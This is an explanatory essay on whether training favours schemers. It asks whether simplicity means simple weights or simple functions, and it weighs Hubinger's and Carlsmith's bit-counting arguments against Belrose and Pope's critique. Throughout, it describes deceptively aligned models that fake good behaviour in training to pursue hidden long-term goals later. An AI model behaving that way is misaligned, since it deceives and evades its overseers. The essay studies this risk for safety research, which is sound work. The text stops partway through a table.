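# Simple weights or simple functions: what simplicity means in arguments that training produces schemers

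## What is the difference between simple weights and a simple function?

In AI safety research, a schemer, also called a deceptively aligned model, is a model that performs well in training because doing so serves a long-term goal its trainers did not intend. The worry is that ordinary training could produce a schemer by accident, and that tests would miss it because a schemer has every reason to do well on them. Some arguments for expecting this outcome rest on the claims that a schemer is simpler than a model that shares its trainers' aims and that training favours simple models. Their strength depends on what "simple" describes. A trained neural network is both a long list of numbers (its weights) and a rule for turning inputs into outputs (its function), and the rule can be simple even when the numbers are not.

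### What training leaves open

A neural network's weights are numbers. The network multiplies its input by some of them, adds up the results, puts the sums through a fixed nonlinear step, and repeats this in each layer to produce an output. The weights determine the network's function, which is the rule that assigns an output to every possible input. Training is a search for good weights. The standard method, gradient descent, starts from random weights and measures the error on some training examples (the loss). It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats these steps from the new weights.

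Any number of functions can fit a given set of examples perfectly and disagree on new cases (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, 2026), so low error on the examples does not determine what the network does elsewhere. Inductive bias is whatever makes training pick one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. This usage goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, whose definition, quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), is any basis for preferring one generalization to another apart from consistency with the training examples. The network's architecture or its starting weights can supply such a bias.

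Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* Researchers trained an agent to collect a gold coin in a video game, and in every training level the coin was at the edge of the screen. An agent that goes for the coin and an agent that runs to the right earn the same score on all of those levels. The two agents behave differently if someone moves the coin, and training had produced the one that runs to the right.

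The trainers could fix this by moving the coin around during training, but varying the training in this way doesn't work against a schemer. Two coding assistants might both write correct, well-documented code in every exercise, the first because it wants to help. The second understands what its trainers want just as well, but it does what they want because good marks will get it deployed, and it expects to pursue something else once it is. More exercises won't distinguish them, because the second assistant will do well on those too. Their behavior will differ only once the second judges that it is time to pursue its other goal. As Hubinger says, which of the two training produces is therefore a question about inductive bias.

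Writers define "schemer" differently. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, reserves the term for a model that plays along with training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A model that only wants a high score on its current task may also fake good motives, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as a schemer. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is trained with standard methods, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than humans. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) uses the word more loosely, for any covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The commentator N8 Programs (2026) follows the stricter usage in *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* and sees "sparks of scheming" in current models, but not yet full scheming.

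### Bits, priors and shortest programs

People arguing about simplicity usually measure it in bits. An outcome with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits, so each bit stands for one halving of probability. One chance in two is 1 bit, one in eight is 3 bits, one in 1,024 is 10 bits, and about one in a million is 20 bits. Carlsmith imagines a murder in a town of a thousand equally suspect people. If half of them are men, it takes one bit of evidence to establish that the murderer is a man, and about ten to single out one person.

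Bits also measure length. Suppose four messages have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. An efficient code for them is 0, 10, 110 and 111, where each codeword is exactly log₂(1/P) symbols long. More probable messages get shorter codewords, so choosing a code is in effect choosing a probability distribution. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, concludes that calling something "simple" or "compressible" is relative to a code, just as calling it "probable" is relative to a distribution.

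A prior is a probability assigned to each candidate solution before the data are seen. A prior probability of 2⁻ᵏ corresponds to k bits. If two candidates fit the data equally well, the data don't change the ratio of their probabilities, so a candidate with ten fewer bits stays about 1,000 times as probable. A few bits can therefore matter in arguments about schemers, provided that training selects solutions in proportion to some such prior. Carlsmith uses the term "trivial simplicity" for the case where "simple" just means "has a high prior". Simple solutions are then likelier by definition, and we learn nothing about training. The claim that simple solutions are likelier has content only if the measure of simplicity doesn't presuppose the prior.

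The best-known candidate is Kolmogorov complexity. For a string of symbols x and a universal machine U (a computer that can run any program), it is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

The K of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a tiny K because a one-line loop prints them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million bits, since no program does much better than listing them. Similarly, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes a function f. When there are few possible inputs, we can write the whole function out as a string. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output.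 The inputs have 128 combinations, so each function is a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. The function that always outputs "no" has a very short program, but most of the others have none much shorter than 128 bits.

A string's Kolmogorov complexity, K, depends on the machine. A program written for one machine will run on another with an interpreter in front of it, so a string's complexities on the two machines differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every string. Textbooks often treat this constant as harmless, which is true for very long strings because it is negligible compared with their total complexity.

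The choice of machine can decide which of two particular objects counts as simpler. Given any machine U and any string s, however complicated, we can build a new machine on which the program "0" prints s, and "1" followed by a program p does whatever U does with p. On the new machine, s has a one-bit program, and every other string needs at most one bit more than before. The theorem about the constant still holds because the constant is large enough to cover the change. Sterkenburg says that, for a given sequence, the difference between two choices of machine "can be literally anything", and Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that no encoding-independent fact settles which models are simple. Nobody would choose such a contrived machine, and Carlsmith's impression is that different measures of complexity often agree in practice. But an interpreter from one ordinary programming language to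 another easily runs to thousands of bits. A difference of ten or fifty bits is well within that margin, so a claim that one model's goal is simpler than another's by that much needs some reason to prefer one machine.

### One function, many weights

The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function that those weights compute. In symbols it sends θ, the full list of weights, to f_θ. Many settings can lead to the same function, and a network with a single hidden unit is enough to show it. The network has one input x and two weights, w and v:

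output = v · max(0, w·x)

The middle step, called a ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose w is positive. Then w·x is positive exactly when x is, so max(0, w·x) equals w · max(0, x), and

output = (v·w) · max(0, x)

When w is positive, the function depends only on the product vw. The pairs (w, v) = (1, 2), (2, 1), (4, 0.5) and (100, 0.02) all give a function that doubles a positive input and returns zero otherwise. On a graph with w and v as its axes, the settings with positive w and vw = 2 form an infinitely long curve, and they all compute this same function.

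Now let w be a number with a thousand random decimal digits, and set v = 2/w. The function has not changed, and its program still fits on one line, but writing down w takes about 3,300 bits, because each decimal digit carries about 3.3. No short program prints these random digits, whereas a short program can print the digits of π, even though they are endless. The network's weights are therefore complex even by Kolmogorov's measure, while its function is about as simple as a function can be.

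Ordinary gradient descent reaches such weights. In this network, each step changes w in proportion to v and v in proportion to w, which keeps w² − v² constant throughout training if the steps are very small. A run that starts at w = 1, v = 0.5 and learns to double positive inputs therefore ends near w = 1.552, v = 1.288. If the starting weights are random, their random digits carry through into the final weights.

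Not all of those digits are needed. Rounding to 1.55 and 1.29 gives a product of 1.9995, which is good enough for most purposes, and moving along the curve to (1, 2) gives a product of exactly 2 with a very short description. Weight description length is the number of bits needed to write down a network's weights, under a stated code, precisely enough to preserve its behaviour. The choice of code matters because the length for this tiny network ranges from a handful of bits to thousands, depending on how much rounding and rearranging the code permits.

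Larger ReLU networks have the same freedom at every hidden unit. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and any bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the function unchanged. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) shows that this rescaling can make the usual distances between weight settings arbitrarily large. The function stays the same because of how the ReLU behaves, and when *Flat oceans* (2026) applies the same rescaling to networks with GELU, a smoothed relative of the ReLU, the outputs change. Other redundancies exist whichever nonlinear step the network uses. For instance, if v is zero, changing w doesn't affect the function.

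### Short programs with complex-looking outputs

A function can also have a short program and still look complex to every practical measurement. For example, a pseudo-random generator turns a short random seed into a long string that looks like the results of coin tosses. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the generator in JAX, a machine learning library. This generator encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. As a function, it takes a position in the sequence and returns the block of digits there.

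Suppose a secure pseudorandom generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits of output. The Kolmogorov complexity of the output is at most 256 bits plus the length of a fairly short program. But a file compressor finds no repeated patterns and returns a file of about a million bits. A better compressor would not help, because by definition no test that runs in a reasonable time (formally, polynomial in the length of the seed) can distinguish a secure generator's output from true randomness by more than a negligible margin. Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer under the same time limit needs nearly one bit of description for every bit of output. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on the conjecture that they do.

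This matters for experiments because no program can compute K in general, so researchers use compression-based measures instead. Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct chunks a compression algorithm breaks a string into. They acknowledge that such measures wrongly rate the digits of π as highly complex, and that the score depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which is not a property of the function. Their method assumes that networks with random weights rarely compute pseudo-random functions. They support this by reporting that they found no function that was both highly probable and highly complex by the Lempel-Ziv count. That is reasonable evidence for small random networks, but the assumption would fail for a network whose weights implement a cipher.

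The digits that seemed incompressible in the one-unit example may have a short description. In practice, the "random" starting weights come from a pseudo-random generator, so the seed, the training code and the data together reproduce those digits. Finzi and colleagues therefore avoid storing weights directly when they estimate how much a network has learned. They note that direct storage can greatly overstate the information in the weights, especially in large models trained on little data.

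A description of that kind is short only because it leaves out the computation needed to run it. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned without human games. The rules of the game and the training algorithm are both simple to describe, but the finished network is large, and producing it takes a great deal of computation. Circuit complexity does count computation, as the number of elementary operations, or of active network components, needed to compute a function.

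Arguments about schemers use all of these measures, often under the name "simplicity". Carlsmith distinguishes two versions. "Re-writing simplicity" measures how long the code would be if someone rewrote the network's algorithm as a program, so it is close to K(f). "Parameter simplicity" measures how few of its parameters the network uses for the algorithm, which is closer to circuit size or the length of the weights.

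| Notion | What it measures | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Weight description length | Bits needed to write down the weights, under a stated code, precisely enough to preserve behaviour | Shorter programs for the same function, and cheaper equivalent weights unless the code allows for them |
| Shortest program, K(f) | Length of the shortest program that computes the function on a chosen machine | The network's actual weights, and the time and memory the program uses |
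| Compressibility of outputs | How far a particular compressor shortens a list of the function's outputs | Patterns the compressor cannot detect, such as a cipher, and behaviour on inputs outside the list |
| Circuit size or running cost | Number of operations or active components needed to compute the function | How briefly one could describe the arrangement of those operations |

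## Why might a schemer be simpler than an aligned model?

A goal such as "make as many paperclips as possible" takes a few words to write down, whereas a full account of what an AI company wants from its assistant would fill a long document. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger bases part of his case for expecting schemers on that difference in length. Unlike a schemer, an aligned model has to contain the long document or something that does the same job.

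### Three models with the same marks

Hubinger assumes that the training tasks are so varied, and include so many cases that would expose a mistaken goal, that no model can do well without fully understanding what its trainers want. He then compares three kinds of model that have this understanding and behave identically throughout training. An internally aligned model has the trainers' goal as its own. A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the trainers want and do it. A schemer has some other goal.

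Hubinger explains the three with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, about people who follow the Bible to the letter. Jesus follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it closely. Blaise Pascal would rather be doing mathematics, but he is afraid of hell. Alex Mallen and Shlegeris start from a similar observation in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Some people expect AIs to pursue reward and others expect them to pursue an almost arbitrary long-term goal, but both can point out that an AI with the motive they expect would do well in reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.

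Hubinger treats simplicity as an inductive bias that could decide between the three models only if training has low path dependence, meaning that it ends up in much the same place whatever route it takes. He leans slightly toward thinking that training works this way, and he has a separate argument for high path dependence that doesn't rely on simplicity.

He divides each model into a world model (what it knows about how things work), an optimizer (the procedure that finds actions to achieve a goal) and the goal itself:

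length of model = length of world model + length of optimizer + length of goal

All three models have to understand the world equally well and need the same general ability to plan, so the first two terms are equal and drop out of the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world model takes a billion bits and the optimizer a million. The internally aligned model needs another 5,000 bits to write out the trainers' goal in full, the corrigible model needs 300 for its instruction for finding that goal, and the schemer needs 40 for "paperclips, forever". The schemer is then 4,960 bits shorter than the internally aligned model and 260 bits shorter than the corrigible one. These differences don't depend on the size of the world model.

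Now suppose the trainers want something more complicated. The internally aligned model's goal gets longer with every added detail. The corrigible model's goal may get longer too, because its instruction has to pick out the right thing in every situation that comes up in training. The schemer's goal stays at 40 bits, because it contains nothing about what the trainers want. Hubinger concludes that the schemer must eventually be the simplest of the three as the training goal becomes more complex. To compare the classes he takes the simplest model in each, which he regards as a good approximation to comparing whole classes. (He also gives a version that counts the models in each class.)

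The argument is much weaker when the training goal is simple. Carlsmith points out that Hubinger and his coauthors judged "minimize next-token prediction error" to be about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, which is part of why Hubinger worries less about scheming in models that have only learned to predict text. Carlsmith also notes that a schemer's competitors include misaligned models that just want a high reward on their current task. Their goal could be short even if human values are very long. In the talk, Hubinger doubts that wanting reward is so simple. "Reward" could mean the output of a mathematical function or the state of some transistors, and he thinks these are awkward to specify for a model whose concepts are mostly about its environment. Neither Carlsmith nor Hubinger measures the length of any of these goals.

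### Weights, code and activations

Hubinger introduces the bias toward simplicity by asking "how complex is it to specify the algorithm in the weights?" He then restates this as a question about how much code it takes to write the algorithm down. These are different quantities, as the one-unit network with a thousand-digit weight showed. A little later in the talk, he also describes simplicity as how carefully one has to aim to hit the right model in the space of all possible models. That depends on the size of the target, which can be large even if no model in it has a short description.

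Carlsmith reads Hubinger as talking mainly about re-writing simplicity, the length of the program, though Hubinger sometimes seems to mean parameter simplicity instead. Carlsmith prefers parameter simplicity because it avoids the arbitrary choice of a programming language and because training has a limited supply of parameters. He adds that using re-writing simplicity means assuming that the network implements something more abstract than itself. If it doesn't, the best "program" for its behavior is just a copy of the network.

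The target version comes close to trivial simplicity, because a large target is just one that training is likely to hit. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that, in this sense of "simple", our intuition that paperclips make a simple goal is no evidence about what training will produce. They also parody the argument by applying it to memorization. A network that memorizes its training examples can do something very simple on all other inputs, such as always giving the same answer, while a network that has learned the real pattern must behave in complicated ways on new inputs. By that reasoning, memorizing should be simpler and training should favor it, yet networks mostly learn real patterns.

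The parody fails because a memorizing network has to store the examples, which takes many bits. Its full description is therefore long, even though its behavior on new inputs is simple. Hubinger's argument avoids the same mistake only if a schemer doesn't need a comparable number of bits that the argument leaves uncounted.

Someone in Hubinger's audience suggested that a schemer must be more complex than an aligned model, because it needs a model of the training process as well as its own goal. Hubinger replied that it needs more computation but no more weights. A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, while its activations are the intermediate results that it computes from a particular input and then discards. Similarly, a chess program's file contains the rules and a search procedure but not the best move in each position, which the program finds by running the search. On Hubinger's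 account, a schemer's weights hold a world model, a planner and a short goal. When a task arrives, the planner infers that pleasing the trainers now will serve the goal later, and uses the world model to work out what would please them. All of this happens in the activations, so the schemer is a little slower, which Hubinger counts against it in a separate argument about speed.

The reply seems right about anything that the shared parts can derive, but the same fact helps aligned models. One comment on the talk argues that a schemer needs some way of referring to the training goal in order to plan for good marks. If the shared world model already contains that reference, an aligned model's goal can use it instead of spelling out what the trainers want. Otherwise, the schemer needs a longer world model than the aligned model does. In the invented example, it would then be wrong to compare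 the 5,000-bit goal with the schemer's 40 bits.

Hubinger's corrigible model in effect uses such a reference, and he doubts that a correct one can be specified in few bits. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a very short rule for finding its mother, but the rule fails if that thing is a person. Similarly, "what this person says" and "what the head of the company says" will usually but not always pick out the same instructions, and a model that has learned the wrong one will score lower when they differ. The remaining disagreement is over how many more bits it takes to refer to exactly the right thing than to refer to any long-term goal at all.

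### Does a schemer need extra parts?

The subtraction in Hubinger's argument works only if the world model and the optimizer are the same in all three models. Carlsmith doubts they would be. A schemer has to reason about why reward is useful to it and about when to stop cooperating, and this reasoning might take extra parameters as well as extra time. Another objection, from the comments on Hubinger's talk, is that it may not be easy to turn a short-term goal into a long-term one. For example, a model might have learned to start wrapping up its work toward the end of a task, and it isn't obvious what the long-term version of that habit would be.

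The subtraction depends on the assumption that a model has what Carlsmith calls a "goal slot", a separate place that holds the goal, attached to an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. He calls this clean goal-directedness. The alternative is messy goal-directedness, in which heuristics, impulses and skills are so tangled that no one part is the goal. He illustrates the difference with two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the job so that he can donate his wages to animal charities. Fred has no feelings about animals and enjoys doing the work efficiently. They are equally intelligent and fit, but Fred will probably do the job better because Bob's compassion interferes with his work. If AI systems are messy in this way, a schemer might not perform as well as an aligned model, and changing its goal would mean changing much else.

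Hubinger treats the three-part division as a convenient simplification and expects real models to be messier. Belrose and Pope reject it. They observe that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling one from separately trained, reusable modules, and they infer that future systems won't have goal slots. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a network trained as a whole might still develop a separable goal.

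Their other example bears more directly on Hubinger's argument. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for possible operation plans, scores each plan for the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the one with the lowest score. Its explicit internal objective is to minimize that risk. But as the system considers more plans, it finds ones that exploit flaws in the scoring, rather than cunning ways to avoid lawsuits. One such plan has the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. We would learn little about what such a system does from the length of its internal objective.

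One reader, replying to their essay, accepts that the first very useful AI systems may have no hidden goals of the relevant kind, but points out that humans seem to have goals, and do scheme, whether or not "goal slot" is a good description of anything in the brain. So messiness doesn't rule out schemers, but it does undermine the calculation, because when goals and skills are mixed together we can't hold the skills constant and compare only the goals.

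### Pointing at a concept

Suppose that models do have goal slots. Carlsmith makes two rough estimates of how much a schemer could then save. For the first, he takes a model with a trillion parameters and supposes that at most 1% of them, or ten billion, go to representing concepts as complex as honesty. If the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes about a million parameters:

10,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000,000

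A schemer whose own goal takes a single parameter would thus save at most 999,999 parameters by leaving honesty out of its goal slot, which is about a millionth of the model's capacity. Carlsmith considers this conservative and notes that an unabridged English dictionary has some 500,000 words. With that many concepts, each would take 20,000 parameters. These figures are averages, not maximums, so a particular concept could take more. The calculation also counts each parameter toward only one concept.

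Even so, the million greatly overstates the schemer's advantage, because it assumes that a model without honesty in its goal slot doesn't have to represent honesty. A schemer has to understand honesty to fake it, so every model in the comparison needs the concept somewhere in its world model. The relevant quantity is therefore conditional complexity, the extra bits needed to specify a goal once the world model is given. Carlsmith credits this point to a 2023 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. He compares the concept of pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of beauty that is imperfect and impermanent. *Wabi-sabi* probably takes longer to learn, but he sees no clear reason why someone who has learned both concepts should need noticeably more parameters to pursue *wabi-sabi* than to pursue pleasure.

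In Hubinger's terms, the goal slot can contain a pointer, such as "go for that", where "that" refers to a concept stored elsewhere. A pointer to a complicated concept could be longer than a pointer to a simple one if the model kept its concepts in something like a numbered database with the simple ones first. In Carlsmith's example, pleasure is number 15 and *wabi-sabi* is number 125,355. In binary, the first number takes 4 digits and the second takes 17, so the pointers differ by 13 bits. Nobody knows whether networks store concepts this way, and as Carlsmith says, one would still have to explain why concepts that take more bits to store should also take more bits to look up.

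He thinks the argument for schemers is stronger if it leaves out storage. Some concepts may be easier than others to turn into goals, for whatever reason. An aligned model has to use one particular concept and a reward-seeker has to use another, but a schemer can use any concept that would make a long-term goal, including whichever is easiest to turn into one. Suppose the concept the trainers want is number 12,634 in the database, reward is number 35,364, and at least one suitable long-term goal is among the first hundred. The pointers then take 14, 16 and at most 7 bits, so the schemer needs at least 7 fewer bits than the aligned model and at least 9 fewer than the reward-seeker.

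Carlsmith's second estimate limits savings of this kind. It assumes the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion. There are exactly 2⁵⁰ strings of 50 binary digits, so every concept can have its own 50-bit label, and an efficient labelling needs no more than 50 bits on average. If the shortest label among non-schemer goals is about average length, and the schemer's label takes almost no bits, the schemer saves at most about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 of the model's trillion parameters, or one twenty-billionth of its capacity.

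The real saving could well be smaller. With 500,000 concepts, 19-bit labels would be enough. Efficient codes also give the shortest labels to whatever comes up most often, and few things come up more often in training than what the trainers want and how they give out reward. Carlsmith therefore thinks that if prominence in training makes a concept simpler to use as a goal, non-schemers benefit too. The saving could also exceed the limit, because the code may not be efficient and a particular concept's label may be longer than average.

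Starting from the world model also makes the choice of language less arbitrary, because the network's own concepts serve as the language. But we can't say which goals are short in that language without knowing how the network turns concepts into goals.

Fifty bits is also a small margin, about six characters of ordinary text. If a schemer needs special machinery to decide when to defect, and that machinery takes even one line of code, the extra length could easily cancel the bits saved by its simpler goal. The argument therefore requires Hubinger's claim that the planner works all this out in the activations to be almost exactly true.

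### What are 50 bits worth?

Whether a 50-bit advantage is trivial or overwhelming depends on how training selects among models. One possibility Carlsmith considers is that simplicity matters only because it contributes to reward: a model that stores its goal in fewer parameters can use the spare ones to do its tasks better. He finds this the most convincing reason to care about simplicity, but on this view 50 spare parameters in a trillion would make almost no difference, and even a million would make very little. He allows that spare parameters could matter more early in training, when the network has built few useful structures and capacity is scarcer. Overall, he thinks that schemers probably can have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be quite small.

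The second possibility is that training favors simple models for their simplicity, apart from any effect on reward. Suppose the probability that training picks a solution is proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the solution's length in bits. A schemer that is 50 bits shorter than the aligned model is then 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times as likely. This ratio depends only on the difference in length, so it doesn't matter that 50 bits is tiny compared with the trillion parameters both models have.

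| Difference in bits | Where the figure comes from | Share of a trillion-parameter model, at one parameter per bit | Odds if probability is proportional to 2^−bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hubinger's guess at the benefit of checking a model's written reasoning | One 500-billionth | 4 to 1 |
| 10 | Hubinger's example of a small gap | One 100-billionth | About 1,000 to 1 |
| 50 | Carlsmith's limit for a pointer | One 20-billionth | About 10¹⁵ to 1 |
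| 10,000 | Hubinger's example of a large gap | One 100-millionth | About 10³⁰¹⁰ to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | Carlsmith's limit for a whole concept | One millionth | About 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ to 1 |

Carlsmith reads Hubinger as assuming a rule of this second kind, but doesn't take it for granted himself. He compares training to someone who is looking very hard for the cheapest house and also has some vague further preferences. He would predict which house they will buy mainly from the price. Hubinger told him that the two possibilities are two views of one question, since we can hold the inductive bias fixed and ask which model gets the most reward, or hold the reward fixed and ask which model the bias prefers. Carlsmith wasn't convinced that this makes the distinction irrelevant.

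A preference for simplicity also might not extend to goals. Hubinger thinks neural networks generalize well because real-world patterns tend to be simple and training favors simple patterns. Carlsmith points out that this explains why simple beliefs would serve a model well, but that goals, unlike beliefs, don't have to match any facts. Training might still favor simplicity in every part of a network, including its goals, but the network's success at prediction doesn't establish that.

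If the proportional rule holds, much depends on whether the schemer performs exactly as well as the aligned model. Carlsmith gives a toy example in which schemer-like goals outnumber the rest by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the range of goals. A hundred steps would then be enough to overcome the schemer's advantage, and training a very large model may take more than a million. But a step can work against the schemer only if the schemer does worse on something. Suppose each training episode favors the aligned model by a hundredth of a bit, perhaps because the schemer is slightly distracted, as Bob was. After 5,000 episodes the schemer's 50-bit lead is gone, and after 10,000 the aligned model is 2⁵⁰ times as likely. If the two perform identically, the lead never shrinks.

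*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott et al., 2026) describes the same trade-off for an idealized learner that starts with a prior over weight settings and updates it by Bayes' rule as it sees more episodes. Regret is the amount by which a policy (a way of acting) falls short of the best possible reward. Depending on how many episodes it has seen, the learner may favor a simple policy with more regret over a complex policy with less. Elliott and colleagues predict that learning moves in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, and their experimental results are consistent with this.

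*Patterning* (2026) applies this result to misaligned AI. Gaining resources or control is useful in many environments, so a tendency to seek them may be simpler to represent than the best policy for each task, and the learner might keep that tendency even if it somewhat reduces reward. This is a conjecture. Complexity in the theorem is the local learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the volume of nearly equally good weight settings shrinks as the allowed loss shrinks, not the length of a pointer. Elliott and colleagues therefore give some support to the idea that training could trade performance for simplicity, but their result doesn't show that a short goal has a low local learning coefficient.

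At the end of his talk, Hubinger says that we are "some number of bits underwater", meaning that training favors schemers by some factor. A modest measure such as combining several models might be enough to overcome 10 bits, but 10,000 may require a fundamental change in how we train models. He doesn't know which is closer, though he told a commenter that a gap of only one or two bits in either direction would surprise him for almost any training setup.

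Hubinger's bits measure ratios of probability, while Carlsmith's 50 bits measure the length of a label, and the two are interchangeable only under the proportional rule. Under that rule, Carlsmith's limit would put us much nearer to Hubinger's shallow case than to his deep one, if schemers and aligned models differ only in their pointers. Fifty bits would still be a serious problem. Hubinger guesses that checking a model's written reasoning for signs of deception gains about two bits, so it would take 25 independent measures of that strength to bring the odds back to even.

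## Does it matter whether one counts functions, programs or weight settings?

Hubinger also makes a version of his argument that counts models instead of measuring their length. An aligned model needs a fairly specific goal, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, as long as doing well in training is a good way to achieve it. So more schemers than aligned models would get the highest scores in training, and unless we have some further reason to think otherwise, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously until someone gives a good reason to dismiss it.

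Carlsmith also notes that the space of possible goals seems infinite, so "more" can't just mean a larger number. We need a measure, which is a rule for how much each possibility counts. We could count all functions equally, or all programs of a given length, or all settings of a network's weights, and the choice can reverse the answer.

### Counting functions

Belrose and Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything general. Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers (0 to 19,998), so the number of functions from questions to answers is

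19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

The network saw 992 problems in training. A function that gets all of those right can give any answers to the rest, so about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions have a perfect training score. Only one of them is addition. If training picked among them at random, each unseen answer would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right, and the network would typically get about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million questions right. Roughly one in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets more than half of the new questions right, a share too small for standard high-precision software to compute when Belrose and Pope tried. Real networks trained on this problem do generalize to new sums.

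Belrose and Pope cite evidence that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks classified nearly all of their training examples correctly but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%. Counting functions also suggests that wider networks, which can represent more functions, should generalize worse, but in practice they usually generalize better.

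Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favor any of them. Its answers depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If the only two are "it happens" and "it doesn't", everything has a 50% chance. They also reject the hazy argument, because people could have argued in the same way that there are lots of ways for a network to memorize. They put the chance that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less.

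Carlsmith replied in the comments with an analogy. Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, it's reasonable to give a Chinese restaurant a high probability. Then we learn that Bob also chose between a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and played golf. Guessing from the number of options would have failed there, but that tells us little about where he ate. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks it would have been reasonable to take memorization seriously before anyone had the evidence, and that the evidence against memorization doesn't by itself make schemers unlikely. He would think schemers less likely if the evidence showed that training prefers some type of model and that schemers aren't of that type. But the obvious candidate for what training prefers is simplicity,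 which leads back to the argument that schemers are simple.

Carlsmith also answered their parody of the simplicity argument, in which memorizing counts as simpler than generalizing. He doesn't think it is simple to fit the training examples and then follow a completely different rule everywhere else. And if networks that generalize have simplicity in common, it would be odd to expect a bias toward simplicity to produce memorization.

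The restaurant analogy is a fair defense of the hazy argument, which concludes only that we should give schemers some probability. It doesn't defend the strict argument, which assumes that training is about equally likely to pick any of the things counted. For functions, the addition example shows that this assumption is wrong by an astronomical factor.

### Programs with unused bits

Hubinger agrees that counting functions fails. He counts programs instead, including those that contain bits they never use. Suppose a general program for some task takes 100 bits, while a memorizing program takes 200 bits to reproduce the training answers and another 300 to specify its answers to everything else. If we count functions, the memorizers outnumber the general solution by 2³⁰⁰ to 1.

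If we write every program as a string of 500 bits, the general program uses the first 100 and ignores the other 400, so 2⁴⁰⁰ different strings run it. Each memorizer uses all 500 bits, so the 2³⁰⁰ memorizers have only 2³⁰⁰ strings in total. Strings that run the general program therefore outnumber strings that run a memorizer by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. Hubinger compares the unused bits to comments in computer code, which a programmer can add without changing what the program does.

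The addition example gives the same result. Each answer is one of 19,999 possibilities and takes about 14.3 bits to store, so a program that memorizes 992 answers needs at least 14,200 bits for them. If a program that adds takes 1,000 bits, it outweighs all the memorizers together by about 2¹³²⁰⁰ to 1. Under a uniform distribution over functions, addition's short program makes no difference, because every function, including addition, is assigned about 1.4 billion bits.

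The calculation above used only 500 bits, although Hubinger says that counting arguments work over infinite strings of bits and fail over finite ones. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) spell out a finite version in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. Every program ends with a marker, "END", and the computer ignores whatever comes after it. If all strings of some fixed length are equally likely, a function with a k-bit program (marker included) has a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ, however long the strings are, provided they can hold every program we want to compare.

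The argument does depend on the padding. If we list every valid description once, with nothing after the marker, and pick one at random, a short description is no more likely than a long one, and a memorizer is again the more likely pick. Buzaglo and colleagues give this as the case where the argument fails.

### A million schemers against one aligned program

The same way of counting can favor schemers. To show this, Hubinger assumes that the simplest aligned program is simpler than any individual schemer, though he thinks the opposite is probably true, which would make his case stronger. He takes the world model and the planner to be the same for both, so only the bits for the goal need comparing. Suppose the aligned program's goal takes 40 bits. A schemer needs 30 bits for what all schemers have in common, roughly "pursue the following over the long term", and 20 bits to name what it pursues.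 Twenty bits can name 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different goals.

| | Bits | Prior probability | Number of 50-bit strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aligned program | 40 | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 1,024 |
| One particular schemer | 30 + 20 = 50 | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 1 |
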